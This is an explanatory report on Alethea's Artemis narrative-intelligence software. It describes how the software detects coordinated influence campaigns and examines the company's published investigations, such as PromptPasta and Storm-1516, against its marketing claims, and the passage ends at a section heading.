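# Alethea's Artemis platform and how it detects coordinated influence campaigns

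## What is Artemis, and what is it meant to detect?

Artemis is commercial software made by Alethea, a company headquartered in New York. It monitors online conversation for damaging stories and for groups of accounts that appear to act together. It covers large social networks, smaller alternative platforms, blogs and forums, and Alethea's analysts help customers interpret the findings.

Alethea launched Artemis on October 5, 2023. *The Ultimate Weapon in the Fight Against Disinformation* (2023), Alethea's press release for the launch, divided the product's work into three stages. In the first, detection, the user sees where online a story may have begun, which Alethea calls origination detection. In the second, assessment, the user receives alerts about who is spreading the story and what kind of threat it poses, such as a boycott or violence. In the third, mitigation, customers originally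 acted on the findings themselves. According to Alethea, some answered a story before it went viral, some exposed the people behind it to the press, and others took legal action.

Alethea describes its market as the Fortune 500, private companies and nonprofits. According to its *What is narrative intelligence?*, three kinds of executive do most of the buying within large organizations. Heads of communications come after a boycott or a viral story, heads of information security when false rumors of a data breach or a deepfake of an executive circulate, and heads of physical security when someone publishes an executive's private details or organizes a protest at a company site. Carahsoft, a reseller, also offers Alethea's technology to public agencies, defense bodies and their contractors on its page *Detect IO and Threats of Violence to Protect Your People and Mission*. According to Alethea's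 *Our Platform*, customers can run the software themselves or work closely with the company's staff.

Alethea's clients pay mostly for early warning. In *Our Method*, Alethea promises to find a campaign while it consists of a few posts that hardly anyone has read, and its product page, *Artemis*, claims a lead of up to three weeks before a story trends. Neither page gives data to support these claims. In Brewster (2023), *Cybersecurity startup Alethea is helping corporations and individuals detect and mitigate misinformation*, Alethea's founder and chief executive, Lisa Kaplan, said such a lead could be used for "pre-bunking", which means giving customers, investors or staff accurate information before the false version reaches them. The trade publication EM360Tech provides some outside evidence of demand. It cites a finding by Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology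 purchases, that 79% of top executives had dealt with disinformation problems in the previous three years, but only 38% had any mechanism for responding.

### Coordination, inauthenticity and falsehood

A narrative is a story or claim that many posts repeat in different words, such as "this politician secretly bought a ranch". An influence campaign is an organized effort to change what people believe or do by spreading narratives. Coordination means accounts acting together, openly or in secret, whether what they say is true or false. It is coordinated inauthentic behavior only if the accounts also mislead people about who they are or what they are doing.

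Suppose the members of a singer's fan club agree to post her album's release date at noon, each under their own name. They are coordinating, but nothing about it is fake. If a marketing agency then invents fifty more fans and has their accounts post the same date, that is coordinated inauthentic behavior, even though the posts are true. A man with a grudge also lies that she has cancelled her tour, but he is acting alone, so there is no network for software to find.

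A tool that looks only for accounts acting together will therefore flag the fan club as well as the agency, and it will miss the liar. Alethea first described the feature in *The First of its Kind Tool in the Fight Against Disinformation*, a blog post about the launch. It wrote that its "coordination" models detect accounts that show evidence of acting together, which leaves open whether the accounts are fake. Its later sales material is less precise. In a comparison with rival tools, Alethea advertises that Artemis "detects if backlash is real or a coordinated pile-on", but a backlash can be both, as when angry customers openly organize a boycott.

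Kaplan told Brewster that Alethea's job "isn't to decide what's true and what's false" but to show customers how activity in networks known for spreading false stories may threaten them. She defined disinformation as false or misleading content that someone creates and distributes to do harm, and misinformation as such content that people share unintentionally. By those definitions, calling a post disinformation requires judging both its accuracy and its author's intent, and evidence that accounts posted in concert doesn't establish either. Yet Alethea sells Artemis as a tool against disinformation, so either an analyst or the customer has to make those judgments. The European Union's foreign service avoids this difficulty by leaving falsehood out of its definition of foreign information manipulation, which EM360Tech paraphrases as manipulative, intentional and coordinated behavior by state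 or non-state actors.

Attribution means identifying the person, group or state behind a campaign, and it is a separate step from detection. An investigator might spot the fifty invented fans because they all post within the same minute, yet have no idea which agency runs them. Alethea uses the word more broadly, both for identifying a "coordinated network" and for recognizing a state-aligned operation, so readers of its material have to check each time which of the two it has done. Recognizing a state-aligned operation can require a different kind of evidence. For example, Alethea relies on a September 2024 affidavit from the US Department of Justice to name the organization behind Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign. The affidavit points to the Social Design Agency.

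### From a Senate campaign to a software company

Kaplan came to the subject through politics. She had worked as a Senate aide and, at the consultancy PwC, as an adviser to the State Department, according to *Lisa Kaplan*, a biography from George Mason University's National Security Institute, where she has been a fellow. In 2018 she was digital director of the reelection campaign of Angus King, an independent senator from Maine. There she encountered false stories spread by both real people and organized networks, and noticed that the people spreading disinformation kept using the same strategies. She wrote a playbook for responding to them and concluded that companies were exposed to the same tactics.

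She founded the business, then named Alethea Group, in 2019. Kaplan told Brewster that "we started as a service," with her staff working out how to detect and counter campaigns for clients, and only later built Artemis to automate the techniques that had worked. The software was still in a closed trial with about eight customers in February 2023, and it went on general sale that October.

Two funding rounds paid for the change. Ballistic Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity companies, led the first, for $10 million. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led the second, for $20 million, with Ballistic and Hakluyt Capital taking part. That brought the total to $34 million, according to Parsers VC's *Alethea Secures $20M in Series B Funding* (2024). Press coverage that the National Security Institute lists for Kaplan dates the first round to November 2, 2022 and the second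 to April 9, 2024.

Most of what Alethea has added since then concerns what a customer does after an alert. The exception is Risk Radar, a live dashboard released on June 5, 2025, which shows a customer's risks by topic and compares the activity around each with its normal level (Alethea, 2025).

The Mitigation Suite followed in early 2026. It is an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little prompting, and it drafts rebuttals, press releases and social media posts in the customer's style. It also writes takedown requests and holding statements, which are short texts a company puts out while it is still establishing the facts. Alethea updated two of the underlying models at the same time, one that distinguishes between easily confused people or organizations and one that identifies genuine threats of violence.

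A March 2026 partnership with Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, added checks for AI-generated or manipulated audio, video, images and text. According to Alethea, Reality Defender tests an item, and Artemis shows where it is circulating and how people are using it.

Alethea (2026) then announced takedown agents on April 9. When Artemis finds a post that breaks a platform's rules, an agent drafts a removal request that cites the relevant policy and attaches the evidence. The customer reviews and submits the request. Alethea overstates this capability when it says in the announcement that it "removes violative content", because the platform decides whether to remove the post.

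The newest release is Artemis for Security, available since September 15, 2026. In a fact sheet published three days later, Alethea (2026) wrote that the release automates takedown work and response packages "with autonomous or human-reviewed action". In April, a person still had to send every request. The fact sheet does not specify which steps the new version can take without a person.

Alethea's Artemis is unrelated to the cybersecurity start-up of the same name, which raised $70 million, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. The start-up sells an alternative to Splunk, a system that companies use to collect and search their security data. By October the trade press was calling it "Artemis Security", for instance in Salivio (2026), *Artemis Security names Arun Singh Chief Growth Officer*. Alethea is also separate from alethea.ai, a company that works in generative AI and synthetic media.

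### What "narrative intelligence" means

Alethea places Artemis in a software category known as narrative intelligence. It defines the field as detecting, attributing and helping to mitigate coordinated online disinformation campaigns, and includes executive impersonation, brand attacks, deepfakes and online signs of impending physical violence. Gartner's *Narrative Intelligence Reviews and Ratings* defines the category as tools that help organizations detect and monitor narratives early, using sources such as social media, news, the dark web and internal communications. The tools analyze how narratives evolve, what adversaries intend and how influence operations work.

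Alethea's definition starts with a campaign, which makes coordination and falsehood part of the definition, while Gartner's starts with a narrative, which may have no campaign behind it. In Gartner's *Emerging Tech AI Vendor Race* (2026), narrative intelligence is one of three parts of "disinformation security", alongside proving that content is authentic and preventing impersonation. Alethea's category is broader because it includes some of the other two parts. The two companies are closer on responding to campaigns than their definitions suggest. In Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), the analyst Apeksha Kaushik described narrative intelligence as countering campaigns as well as identifying them.

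Both companies contrast the category with social listening, an older kind of software that counts how often people mention a brand and scores whether the mentions are friendly or hostile. If mentions of a bank triple overnight and most of them are angry, a social listening tool will report that. It may not show whether thousands of customers have lost access to their accounts or a few hundred accounts are repeating an invented story that the bank is insolvent. A narrative intelligence tool is supposed to group the posts by story, look for the earliest ones, and examine the accounts behind them for signs that they are acting together. Alethea summarizes social listening as brand, sentiment and volume, and its own product as narrative, actor and risk.

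Artemis overlaps with social listening tools because it still relies partly on counting, with other analysis built on top. Alethea's product page lists sentiment and the speed at which a story spreads among the inputs to its risk scores, alongside coordination and intent, and much of Risk Radar is a comparison of volumes. Alethea says social listening tools "cannot" separate organic discussion from manipulation, but it competes with those tools. Gartner has made a milder criticism. *Blackbird.AI Is Positioned As A Market Shaper by Gartner* (2026) includes a passage from Gartner's June 2026 market report that describes older listening tools as easily fooled by coordinated bot farms.

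The dates do not support the claim in Alethea's fact sheet that narrative intelligence is its own category "and Alethea pioneered it". On June 30, 2021, more than two years before Artemis went on sale, Zignal Labs (2021) was already calling itself a developer of narrative intelligence solutions and selling a "Narrative Intelligence Cloud". The feature it announced that day detected narratives as they emerged and reported their size, origins and speed, and the company had added fringe sources such as 4chan and Gab. Another rival, Blackbird.AI, was selling "narrative and risk intelligence" by June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Blackbird.AI raises $20M to help brands combat disinformation and false narratives* (2023). Alethea's launch release, four months later, does not contain the phrase "narrative intelligence", but the company was using it by June 2025, in the announcement of Risk Radar.

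The term had also spread beyond software vendors by then. FPRI (2024), a foreign policy think tank, used it for the study of propaganda and disinformation in openly available sources. Cyabra (2026), another rival, dates Gartner's first formal definition and assessment of the market to June 2026. Gartner's review site now lists Artemis among 15 narrative intelligence products, but Artemis has no user reviews there yet.

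Alethea can more modestly claim to be an early entrant, because Kaplan's staff were investigating campaigns for clients from 2019, whatever they called the work. That does not make it the first, since Blackbird.AI dates its own founding to 2017.

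## How do Artemis and Alethea's analysts find a campaign?

Artemis collects posts, groups them into narratives, looks for accounts acting together and alerts the customer to anything that seems dangerous. People then decide what an alert means and how to respond to it. Alethea has published an outline of this process but few technical details. Some of its pages divide the work into three phases, while its introduction to narrative intelligence counts attribution as a separate fourth phase. The table breaks the company's descriptions into seven smaller steps.

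| Step | Input | Output | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Posts, articles and web pages from large platforms, fringe forums and blogs | A pool of material to search | Which sites, how much of each, and how Alethea gets access |
| Grouping | Posts relevant to a customer | Sets of posts that tell the same story | The method, and how alike two posts must be |
| Origination detection | The posts in one narrative | Where the story may have begun | How the software connects early posts to later ones |
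| Coordination detection | The accounts spreading the narrative | Clusters of accounts that seem to act together | How much each signal counts, and the threshold for a cluster |
| Risk scoring | The narrative, its spread and its accounts | A rating of how serious the threat is | The weight of each factor |
| Alert | The rating and the evidence behind it | A warning about the threat and the people driving it | The score that triggers a warning, and the error rate |
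| Review and response | The alert | A judgment, then a statement, a takedown request or a decision to do nothing | Whether an analyst checks alerts before customers see them |

### Following one post

Suppose an anonymous user writes on a small forum that a dairy company has covered up a listeria outbreak. Artemis can find the post only if it collects from that forum, but Alethea describes its sources in general terms such as "fringe forums" and "niche communities". Alethea's buyer's guide, *How to evaluate a narrative intelligence platform*, says that some vendors describe their sources this way because of nondisclosure agreements with platforms, but it does not name the vendors.

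Alethea also gives conflicting accounts of whether it covers encrypted messaging. In a September comparison with cybersecurity tools, Alethea (2026) wrote that encrypted platforms are "out of scope by design". But *CCO scenario*, Alethea's page for heads of communications, lists "encrypted-channel observables" among the company's sources. Both could be true if "observables" means traces that reach the open web, such as screenshots or invitation links, but the page does not define the term.

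Next, Artemis has to recognize other versions of the rumor. One person may write that the dairy "hid a listeria outbreak" and another that "there's something in the milk and they know it". Alethea attributes this step to machine learning in its launch post but doesn't name a method. Matthew Kenney, a senior data scientist, hints at one in a company blog post about his work on Artemis, where he mentions pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a lot of data, and in fine-tuning it learns a narrower task from selected examples. The model that Alethea updated in early 2026 to distinguish easily confused names should keep posts about a different dairy out of the group.

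Artemis then looks for the story's origin. In *Our Method*, Alethea claims to detect a narrative's first post "across all open source data". In the launch post, it promised only to show where a narrative "may have emerged". This weaker claim is easier to believe, because the earliest post in a database is not always the first one written. If the dairy rumor began in a private chat, or its author deleted the original, Artemis would identify a later post as the origin.

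According to Kenney, a campaign may start on blogs and message boards, pass through social media and fringe news sites, and end up in the mainstream press. He thinks tracing that route back to its source sets Alethea apart. But the source may have nothing to do with the campaign, since a network of fake accounts can spread a stranger's honest complaint.

The coordination models examine the accounts that repeat the story. At launch, Alethea said they highlight clusters of accounts within conversations that match a user's search. The *CCO scenario* gives a more detailed version, in which Artemis sorts participants into coordinated networks, "high-risk amplifiers" and ideologically motivated individuals, and separates all of them from organic discussion. These groups can overlap, since a committed animal rights activist who joins an organized push against the dairy belongs in at least two of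 them. The customer can inspect the evidence behind the assessment, which makes a doubtful classification easier to challenge.

Alethea arranges what it knows about a threat under four headings, which Alethea defines on its *Our Platform* page:

- **Actors** are the people or organizations behind the activity, such as individuals, competitors or foreign governments.
- **Behaviors** are the tactics they use, including coordination.
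- **Content** covers the posts, videos, articles and websites involved.
- **Targets** are the public figures, population groups or audiences that the activity affects.

In the dairy's case, the content might be a faked lab report, the targets might be parents of young children, and the behavior might be fifty accounts posting the report within a minute. The actor could remain unknown, although Alethea treats behavior as a clue to who is responsible and why.

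The risk score described on Alethea's product page combines coordination, intent, sentiment, speed of spread and amplification, meaning how much other accounts boost a story. A program can count reposts and measure speed directly, but it has to infer intent, because the same angry post could come from a sick customer or a rival's marketing agency. Without knowing how much each factor counts, a customer cannot tell whether a high score reflects good evidence of a campaign or just a popular complaint.

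If the score is high enough, the customer receives an alert. According to Alethea's comparison with social listening tools, the alert describes who is driving the narrative and their network, past behavior and intent.

### Signals of coordination

In its introduction to narrative intelligence, Alethea lists early signs of a campaign: clustered account-creation dates, coordinated posting times, repeated message templates, newly registered lookalike domains and organizing in encrypted channels. The last is hard to see from outside, and ordinary protesters also organize in private chats. Alethea also looks at account history to work out who is behind a campaign. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) covers an October 2026 wave of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, in which fake accounts on X posed as Israelis and French voters. It contains examples of clustered creation dates, synchronized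 posts, older accounts and lookalike domains. The executive summary does not mention Artemis, so the examples show what Alethea's investigators look for, which may differ from what the software can find on its own.

**Creation dates.** Anyone who needs hundreds of fake accounts will probably make them in batches. More than 1,000 accounts spread the Doppelgänger posts, and most of those accounts were created on October 5. All the accounts Alethea sampled were created within the same eight and a half hours. *Account Creation Bursts Suggest Influence Campaign Coordination* (Bellutta, 2023), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, supports using creation dates as a signal. But real people also join in large numbers at once, for example when a rival platform shuts down or a celebrity invites fans to follow her to a new one.

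**Posting times.** A single operator, or a script, can make many accounts post almost simultaneously. In *The Coordination Assessment*, Grégoire (2021) described an attack on his employer, EU DisinfoLab, which investigates disinformation. Accounts posted very similar tweets about the group, sometimes less than three seconds apart, and Twitter later removed around 600 accounts. Breaking news can also make strangers post at almost the same time. Grégoire cites the review site Yelp, which removed more than 1,100 reviews in 2019 after real fans rushed to defend their favorite celebrities with reviews that weren't based on visits to the businesses.

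**Message templates.** Copypasta, identical text posted by many accounts, saves an operator from writing each post separately, but it is easy to spot. Since *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea has used that name for posts in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, repeats one message in slightly different words. Software has to compare meanings as well as wording to catch these posts. Similar posts can also be innocent, because charities and unions often give supporters a text to post, and some supporters rewrite it.

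**Account history.** An account's past can show that it has changed hands or purpose, especially if other accounts changed at the same time. Grégoire describes how the news site Rappler found K-pop fan pages that had gathered followers, then switched names and profile pictures to promote a particular narrative. In another case he cites, the Stanford Internet Observatory noticed four accounts that all switched to a different posting tool for the same few tweets. Simultaneous changes can also be innocent, since a football club's supporters might all change their pictures on the same day to mark an anniversary. A careful operator can also buy accounts with a convincing past. The Doppelgänger network included a few older accounts with photos and biographies, which Alethea suspects the operator bought or already owned.

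**Lookalike domains.** These are web addresses that closely resemble a real organization's, perhaps with a different ending. Someone registered imitations of the French news sites *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* seven seconds apart on May 12, 2025, and one of Israel's Walla! News 90 minutes later. Alethea infers that a single operator was buying in bulk. Companies also buy variations of their own names in bulk to keep them from fraudsters, so a burst of registrations may be defensive. Analysts also can't tell from a registration when a campaign will begin, as the three Doppelgänger sites went unused for 17 months.

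Several signals together are more persuasive than one, unless they all have the same innocent cause. If the dairy really had made people ill, angry customers might open accounts to complain, post within an hour of the evening news and copy the same boycott slogan. Their new accounts would have no history, so they would show four of these signals without any campaign. Grégoire recommends looking for both a network of connected accounts and coordinated behavior within it, because either is common on its own. This would clear many of the dairy's customers, but not those who had organized their boycott in a Facebook group. To clear them, an investigator would have to read their posts and see that they were open about who they were.

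### What the analysts do

Before the software flags anything, Alethea's analysts help data scientists choose the material for training the models, build collections of terms, keywords and "other indicators", and suggest further signs of a concerted campaign, according to Kenney. He does not say whether the indicators include accounts that analysts have linked to earlier campaigns. Including them would be useful because operators often reuse accounts, and Grégoire advises investigators to compare any suspicious network with past cases.

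In *The Leader in AI Risk Management Innovation*, Alethea attributes its coordination models to more than six years of analysts' data but cites no patent or technical paper. Kenney said readers will "have to come work with us to find out" how a generic model becomes one that recognizes campaigns.

Training on analysts' cases lets the models learn from campaigns that experienced people have examined closely. But the analysts can supply examples only of campaigns they noticed, so the models may be better at finding similar campaigns than new kinds. Kenney acknowledges that no two campaigns are alike, but argues that their patterns overlap and that deep learning can pick up some that humans miss. This is plausible, but testing it would require campaigns that weren't used in training, preferably ones that someone else discovered.

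After an alert, how much human help customers get depends on what they have bought. In the self-service version, the customer's staff set up alerts, explore narratives and investigate accounts themselves, with some help from AI agents. The managed version has the same software, plus weekly custom reports, tailored assessments and direct work with Alethea's experts. Customers can also feed Artemis data into their own systems, or give senior executives the Risk Radar dashboard without the rest of the platform.

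Analyst support matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. A self-service customer has to decide whether a cluster of accounts is a campaign or a group of friends, and a communications department may never have made that judgment before. With analyst support, the people who built the case also help with the response. They can advise on whether to respond at all and prepare evidence for lawyers or a social media platform, but the client keeps control of its public statements.

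In the *CCO scenario*, Alethea's advice depends on that judgment. It recommends empathy and engagement if the anger is organic, but exposure, counter-messaging and complaints to platforms if it is coordinated. If a dairy mistook its customers for a bot network, it would be accusing people its products had made sick.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is a genuine account or conversation that a detector wrongly flags as coordinated. Even an accurate detector can produce more false positives than correct flags if coordinated accounts are rare.

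In an invented example that does not use Artemis's actual error rates, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are coordinated. The detector catches 90% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are right. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 900 hours to check them all.

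The result improves if the detector makes fewer mistakes or if analysts search where coordinated accounts are more common. The second and third rows below show one example of each, still assuming that the detector catches 90% of coordinated accounts.

| Invented case | Accounts checked | Coordinated | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
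| Whole platform | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Whole platform, stricter detector | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |
| One suspicious conversation | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The stricter detector looks better here than it would in practice, because a higher threshold usually misses more of the coordinated accounts. The third row is more relevant to Artemis. If its models check only accounts in a conversation that a customer has searched for, as Alethea described at launch, a larger share of those accounts may be coordinated. The conversation may also contain no coordinated accounts, in which case every flag would be a false positive.

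Alethea advertises "high-confidence signal filtering" to reduce unnecessary alerts, but its comparison pages give no error rates. Its buyer's guide recommends a trial of 30 to 90 days in which the customer scores how well a product handles false positives, partly by running it on episodes the customer has already experienced. This is sensible if those episodes include a genuine backlash, because a detector that flagged everything would do very well on a test made up only of known campaigns.

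In 2021, Grégoire wanted software to take over some of the checks, but wrote that "only humans can eliminate false positives". Analysts can misread the same clues too, but they can look for an explanation that the model has no data about, such as a union's request that its members post at noon.

### From drafting requests to sending them

The mitigation tools start with an alert, which the Mitigation Suite turns into advice and draft statements. Alethea (2026) released takedown agents in April that also used these alerts. Artemis attached the context, the evidence of coordination and a risk assessment to the alert, and the agent included them in a takedown request, which the customer reviewed and submitted.

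Alethea's *Takedown Agent* product page covers deepfakes, threats of violence, impersonation and coordinated influence campaigns. The first three do not require coordination. One person can make a threat or impersonate an executive, and a reviewer can often judge the post by itself. A complaint about a coordinated campaign is harder to check, because each post may be harmless and the case depends on how the accounts are connected. According to the same page, a platform can take 28 days to process a takedown request. Drafting requests faster saves the customer work but does not shorten that wait.

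In September, Alethea changed its description of the human role. Its company fact sheet says Artemis for Security offers "autonomous or human-reviewed action". The comparison with cybersecurity tools, published the same day, mentions severity scores, automated takedown workflows, a "Crisis Mode" and connections to Slack, Microsoft Teams and PagerDuty, a service that alerts staff on call. The website menu that accompanies Alethea's *Operation Doppelgänger*, dated October 16, markets the product to security teams as a way to "automatically detect and mitigate threats of violence".

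These descriptions don't make clear what the software may do alone. "Autonomous action" could mean that it prepares a request and notifies the right people, one of whom must send it, or that it files the request itself. Security teams have reason to want the second, since a credible threat against an employee may appear at three in the morning. But the review that Alethea required in April gave someone a chance to notice a mistake. If the software can now file complaints about coordinated campaigns without that review, the first person to question a false positive may be a moderator at the platform or the customer whose post was removed.

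## What do Alethea's published investigations show about its claims?

On its product page, Alethea claims that Artemis often finds activity "up to three weeks before it trends". Alethea also claims that the software can detect a narrative's first post "across all open source data", and promises earlier detection and broader coverage than any other product on the market.

Checking the first claim requires knowing when Artemis raised an alert and when the story began to spread widely. Because the claim is worded as "up to" three weeks, a single three-week lead would make it true even if every other lead lasted an hour. Checking the second claim requires independent evidence of where a story began, and checking the third requires testing rival products on the same campaigns. Four of Alethea's investigations include neither alert times nor a test of a rival product, but two of them give some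 indication of what Artemis and the analysts each contributed.

### PromptPasta

In August 2025, Alethea described at least 400 accounts on X that used LLMs to write political replies. The accounts began posting shortly before the US presidential election of November 2024. At first they spread distrust of Kamala Harris, and later praised members of Donald Trump's second administration, especially his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. Over the 90 days before the report, the accounts together posted about 390 times a day, or roughly once per account per day, which means few accounts would have stood out individually.

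Alethea has good evidence that the accounts were fake. Most shared their creation dates with others in the network, and most used stolen, stock or meme images as profile pictures. The accounts posted only replies, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, and mainly during weekday office hours on the US East Coast. Alethea considered whether the shared creation dates had an innocent explanation, such as a major event that made many people join at once, but it found no event big enough.

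One account mistakenly posted what looked like an LLM's error message. Alethea tested several chatbots and got exactly the same message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests, but does not prove, that the account's operator used Gemini. When Alethea asked Gemini about the message, it answered that the text sounded like a Google model's, but this adds little evidence because chatbots often answer such questions wrongly.

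Accounts in the network also contradicted one another. On July 7, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" belonging to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some accounts in a cluster of about 140 then defended the decision, while others attacked Trump and his attorney general. Alethea attributes this to the LLMs echoing other users' posts without a fixed script.

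Artemis had a limited part in the investigation. According to the report, it "detected instances of coordination" among the accounts, mainly from their attributes and posting behavior. Alethea admits that the varied wording made the wider network harder to detect than copypasta, which tools like Artemis can easily match. Alethea does not explain how it found the first accounts, or how many of the 400 its analysts added by hand.

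Other researchers have confirmed that the network existed. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* describes a study by the Bot Blocker Project, a group also known as antibot4navalny. The group counted more than 1,360 accounts, whose posts drew 4.7 million views. A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, too fast for a human to type. If Alethea's 400 accounts are all among the 1,360, its August count included about 30% of them.

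The study also slightly weakens one of Alethea's arguments. About 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024, but genuine users may also join X in the weeks before a presidential election. The election does not, however, explain the typing speed or the error message.

PromptPasta is poor evidence of early warning. Alethea published its report nine months after the network's first posts and doesn't say when Artemis first flagged any of them. By then, other researchers had described the technique. Linvill and Warren's *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), a Clemson University report, documented at least 686 accounts that used LLMs to reply to real users' posts about US elections. It was published five weeks before the vote. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that independent researcher Elise Thomas found several dozen pro-Trump accounts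 and confirmed her suspicions by searching for LLM refusals. It is unclear how much either set of accounts overlaps with Alethea's. The Insider credits Clemson and Alethea with detecting the network first, so Alethea was early to find this network and named the technique, but didn't discover it.

### The drug-company accounts

A month later, Alethea reported another 75 accounts in *AI-Driven Bot Network Targets Pharmaceutical Brands* (2025). The accounts replied to news about drug prices around July 31, 2025, when the Trump administration announced a plan to tie US prices to the lowest in comparable countries.

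Alethea describes the accounts as "directly targeting" drug companies and portraying them as profiteering or careless. But the four main narratives it lists read more like headlines: Trump is pressing companies to lower prices, European drugmakers face both price cuts and tariffs, tariffs could make medicines more expensive, and drug stocks are falling. Some replies undercut Trump's pricing policy, which the network seemed to support. Bots that reply to whatever is in the news would produce the same pattern even if no one had decided to attack the industry. A drug company would want to know whether it was facing a deliberate attack or bots like these before it responded.

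Alethea also estimated that the network "may exceed 1,000 active accounts", with at least 10,000 more in reserve to replace any that X suspended, but it does not explain how it reached either number. The Bot Blocker Project counted 1,360 accounts, which makes the first estimate plausible, although they may not all have been active at once. The reserve estimate has no such support, and unused accounts are hard to count because they have no posts to compare. An investigator could look for idle profiles with matching creation dates and similar names, but Alethea does not say it did this.

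### The Wyoming ranch

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence campaign that specializes in invented scandals. According to EDMO's *Storm-1516*, Clemson researchers identified it in December 2023, and some of its stories have received millions of views. In October 2025, it spread a video claiming that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought a 916,000-acre ranch in Wyoming for $79 million through an offshore company. The timeline below comes from Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation*.

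| Time (US Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21 | Someone registers an imitation of the ranch broker's web address, ending in .us instead of .com |
| October 27, 11:42 a.m. | The account @Its_the_Dr posts the video on X |
| 1:20 p.m. | A second X account posts it |
| About 1:40 p.m. | Gnida Project, a small research account, publicly attributes the story to Storm-1516 |
| 3:03 p.m. | The story reaches a second platform, Truth Social, 3 hours 21 minutes after the first post |
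| 3:42–3:43 p.m. | It reaches Gab, and Silvano Trotta, a French influencer with about 260,000 followers, posts it on X |
| 5:33–6:06 p.m. | It reaches Telegram, Reddit, Minds and Patriots.Win |
| About 7:40 p.m. | Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist, disputes it |
| October 28, 3:04 a.m. | It reaches Gettr |

This investigation is the best published example of what the software adds. Artemis collected 3,538 relevant items over four days, which let Alethea follow the story onto small platforms that few journalists check. It also had @Its_the_Dr and at least four other accounts labeled as past spreaders of Storm-1516 stories, so investigators could quickly look up what each had posted elsewhere. Artemis therefore keeps a record of accounts from earlier campaigns, although Alethea doesn't say whether its coordination models use that record.

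Alethea also seems to have identified the first post correctly, though a local reporter found the same origin within a day. Jean (2025), who reports for a Wyoming newspaper, named the same account in *No, Zelenskyy Isn’t Buying 916,000-Acre Pathfinder Ranches*. The Insider's *Kremlin narrative claims Volodymyr Zelensky bought massive ranch in Wyoming* also traces the story to that account's post, which survives in online archives. Belarus Files' *Did Ukraine's president buy an $80 million farm?* (2025) gives the same date, October 21, for the creation of the fake website.

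This investigation casts doubt on Alethea's claim to cover "all open source data". Alethea counts ten monitored social media platforms, then lists YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and Bitchute separately as "outbound links". That suggests Artemis picked up material on those five sites only when a post elsewhere linked to it. If so, it would have missed an earlier copy of the video on TikTok unless someone had shared the link.

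The case provides little evidence about early warning, because Alethea does not reveal when Artemis first raised an alert. According to Alethea, someone flagged the video as false "right away", and Artemis "helped confirm" the suspicion by identifying the fake website. Gnida Project, which had 634 followers, publicly named the campaign about two hours after the first post. Artemis may have been faster, but the published evidence shows only that it could reconstruct the campaign in detail.

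A three-week lead was impossible for this story because the fake website was only six days old when the video appeared. Less than 16 hours after that, the story was on eight platforms. Alethea calls the website the more strategic signal and advises organizations to watch for such registrations, but it does not claim to have noticed this one before the video appeared. Spotting it would have been difficult because the site imitated a ranch broker rather than Zelenskyy or his government. Alethea counts at least 13 earlier false stories about his property deals, and The Insider's examples of his supposed purchases include a casino in Northern Cyprus and a Tuscan winery. To warn him in advance, an analyst would have had to watch for imitations of almost anyone who sells expensive property.

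Alethea concludes that quick rebuttals stopped the story from going viral. This is plausible, because @Its_the_Dr deleted the post the same day as critical replies accumulated, and earlier Storm-1516 stories often circulated for days before anyone seriously challenged them. But Alethea doesn't compare the story with a similar one that received no rebuttals. It may have spread less for other reasons, such as a broker who was easy to reach and promptly denied it.

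The story also kept spreading after the first rebuttals. Trotta's post came two hours after Gnida Project's warning and drew at least 37,200 views. The next day, a Belarusian television news program repeated the claim, and Wyoming's secretary of state told Jean that the claim was "deeply concerning" and needed investigation. Detector Media found that well-known Russian propaganda channels had amplified the story widely.

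### Iranian pilots on TikTok

In late February 2026, during US military operations in Iran, a group of TikTok accounts posted AI-generated videos of female Iranian fighter pilots saying "Habibi, come to Iran", a play on a popular travel trend. According to Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*, the videos gained more than 25 million views within days and spread to X, YouTube and Meta's platforms.

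The signs of coordination were easier to find than in PromptPasta. All the accounts used the same caption, which software can match exactly. Most were created around February 2026, and many had random strings of letters or variations on "Fatimah" as usernames. The accounts had posted only the pilot videos and other material favorable to the Iranian government. The videos had many near-identical comments, such as "Iran strong".

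Alethea does not say that Artemis found this network. It says the signals are of the kind the software's models "are designed to detect", which would be true even if an analyst had come across the videos by chance on TikTok. It also doesn't say how many accounts were involved or when it noticed them. The case isn't evidence of early detection either, because the 25 million views had already accumulated by the time Alethea published it.

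The view count may also exaggerate the audience. Alethea treats the millions of likes on some accounts with no followers as a sign of artificial amplification. Whoever bought or automated the likes could have done the same with views, yet Alethea cites the 25 million views as evidence of "massive reach".

Alethea does not firmly attribute the accounts to anyone because they contained too little identifying information. It suspects an Iranian information campaign, partly because of the timing, and thinks the purpose may have been to take over protest hashtags such as #WomanLifeFreedom. The published evidence does not rule out that someone was chasing followers for profit. That person would also have had reason to copy a popular trend, use busy hashtags and post during a war. Some of the accounts gained hundreds of thousands of followers within days, which would make them valuable to sell.

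### How the findings changed in later pages

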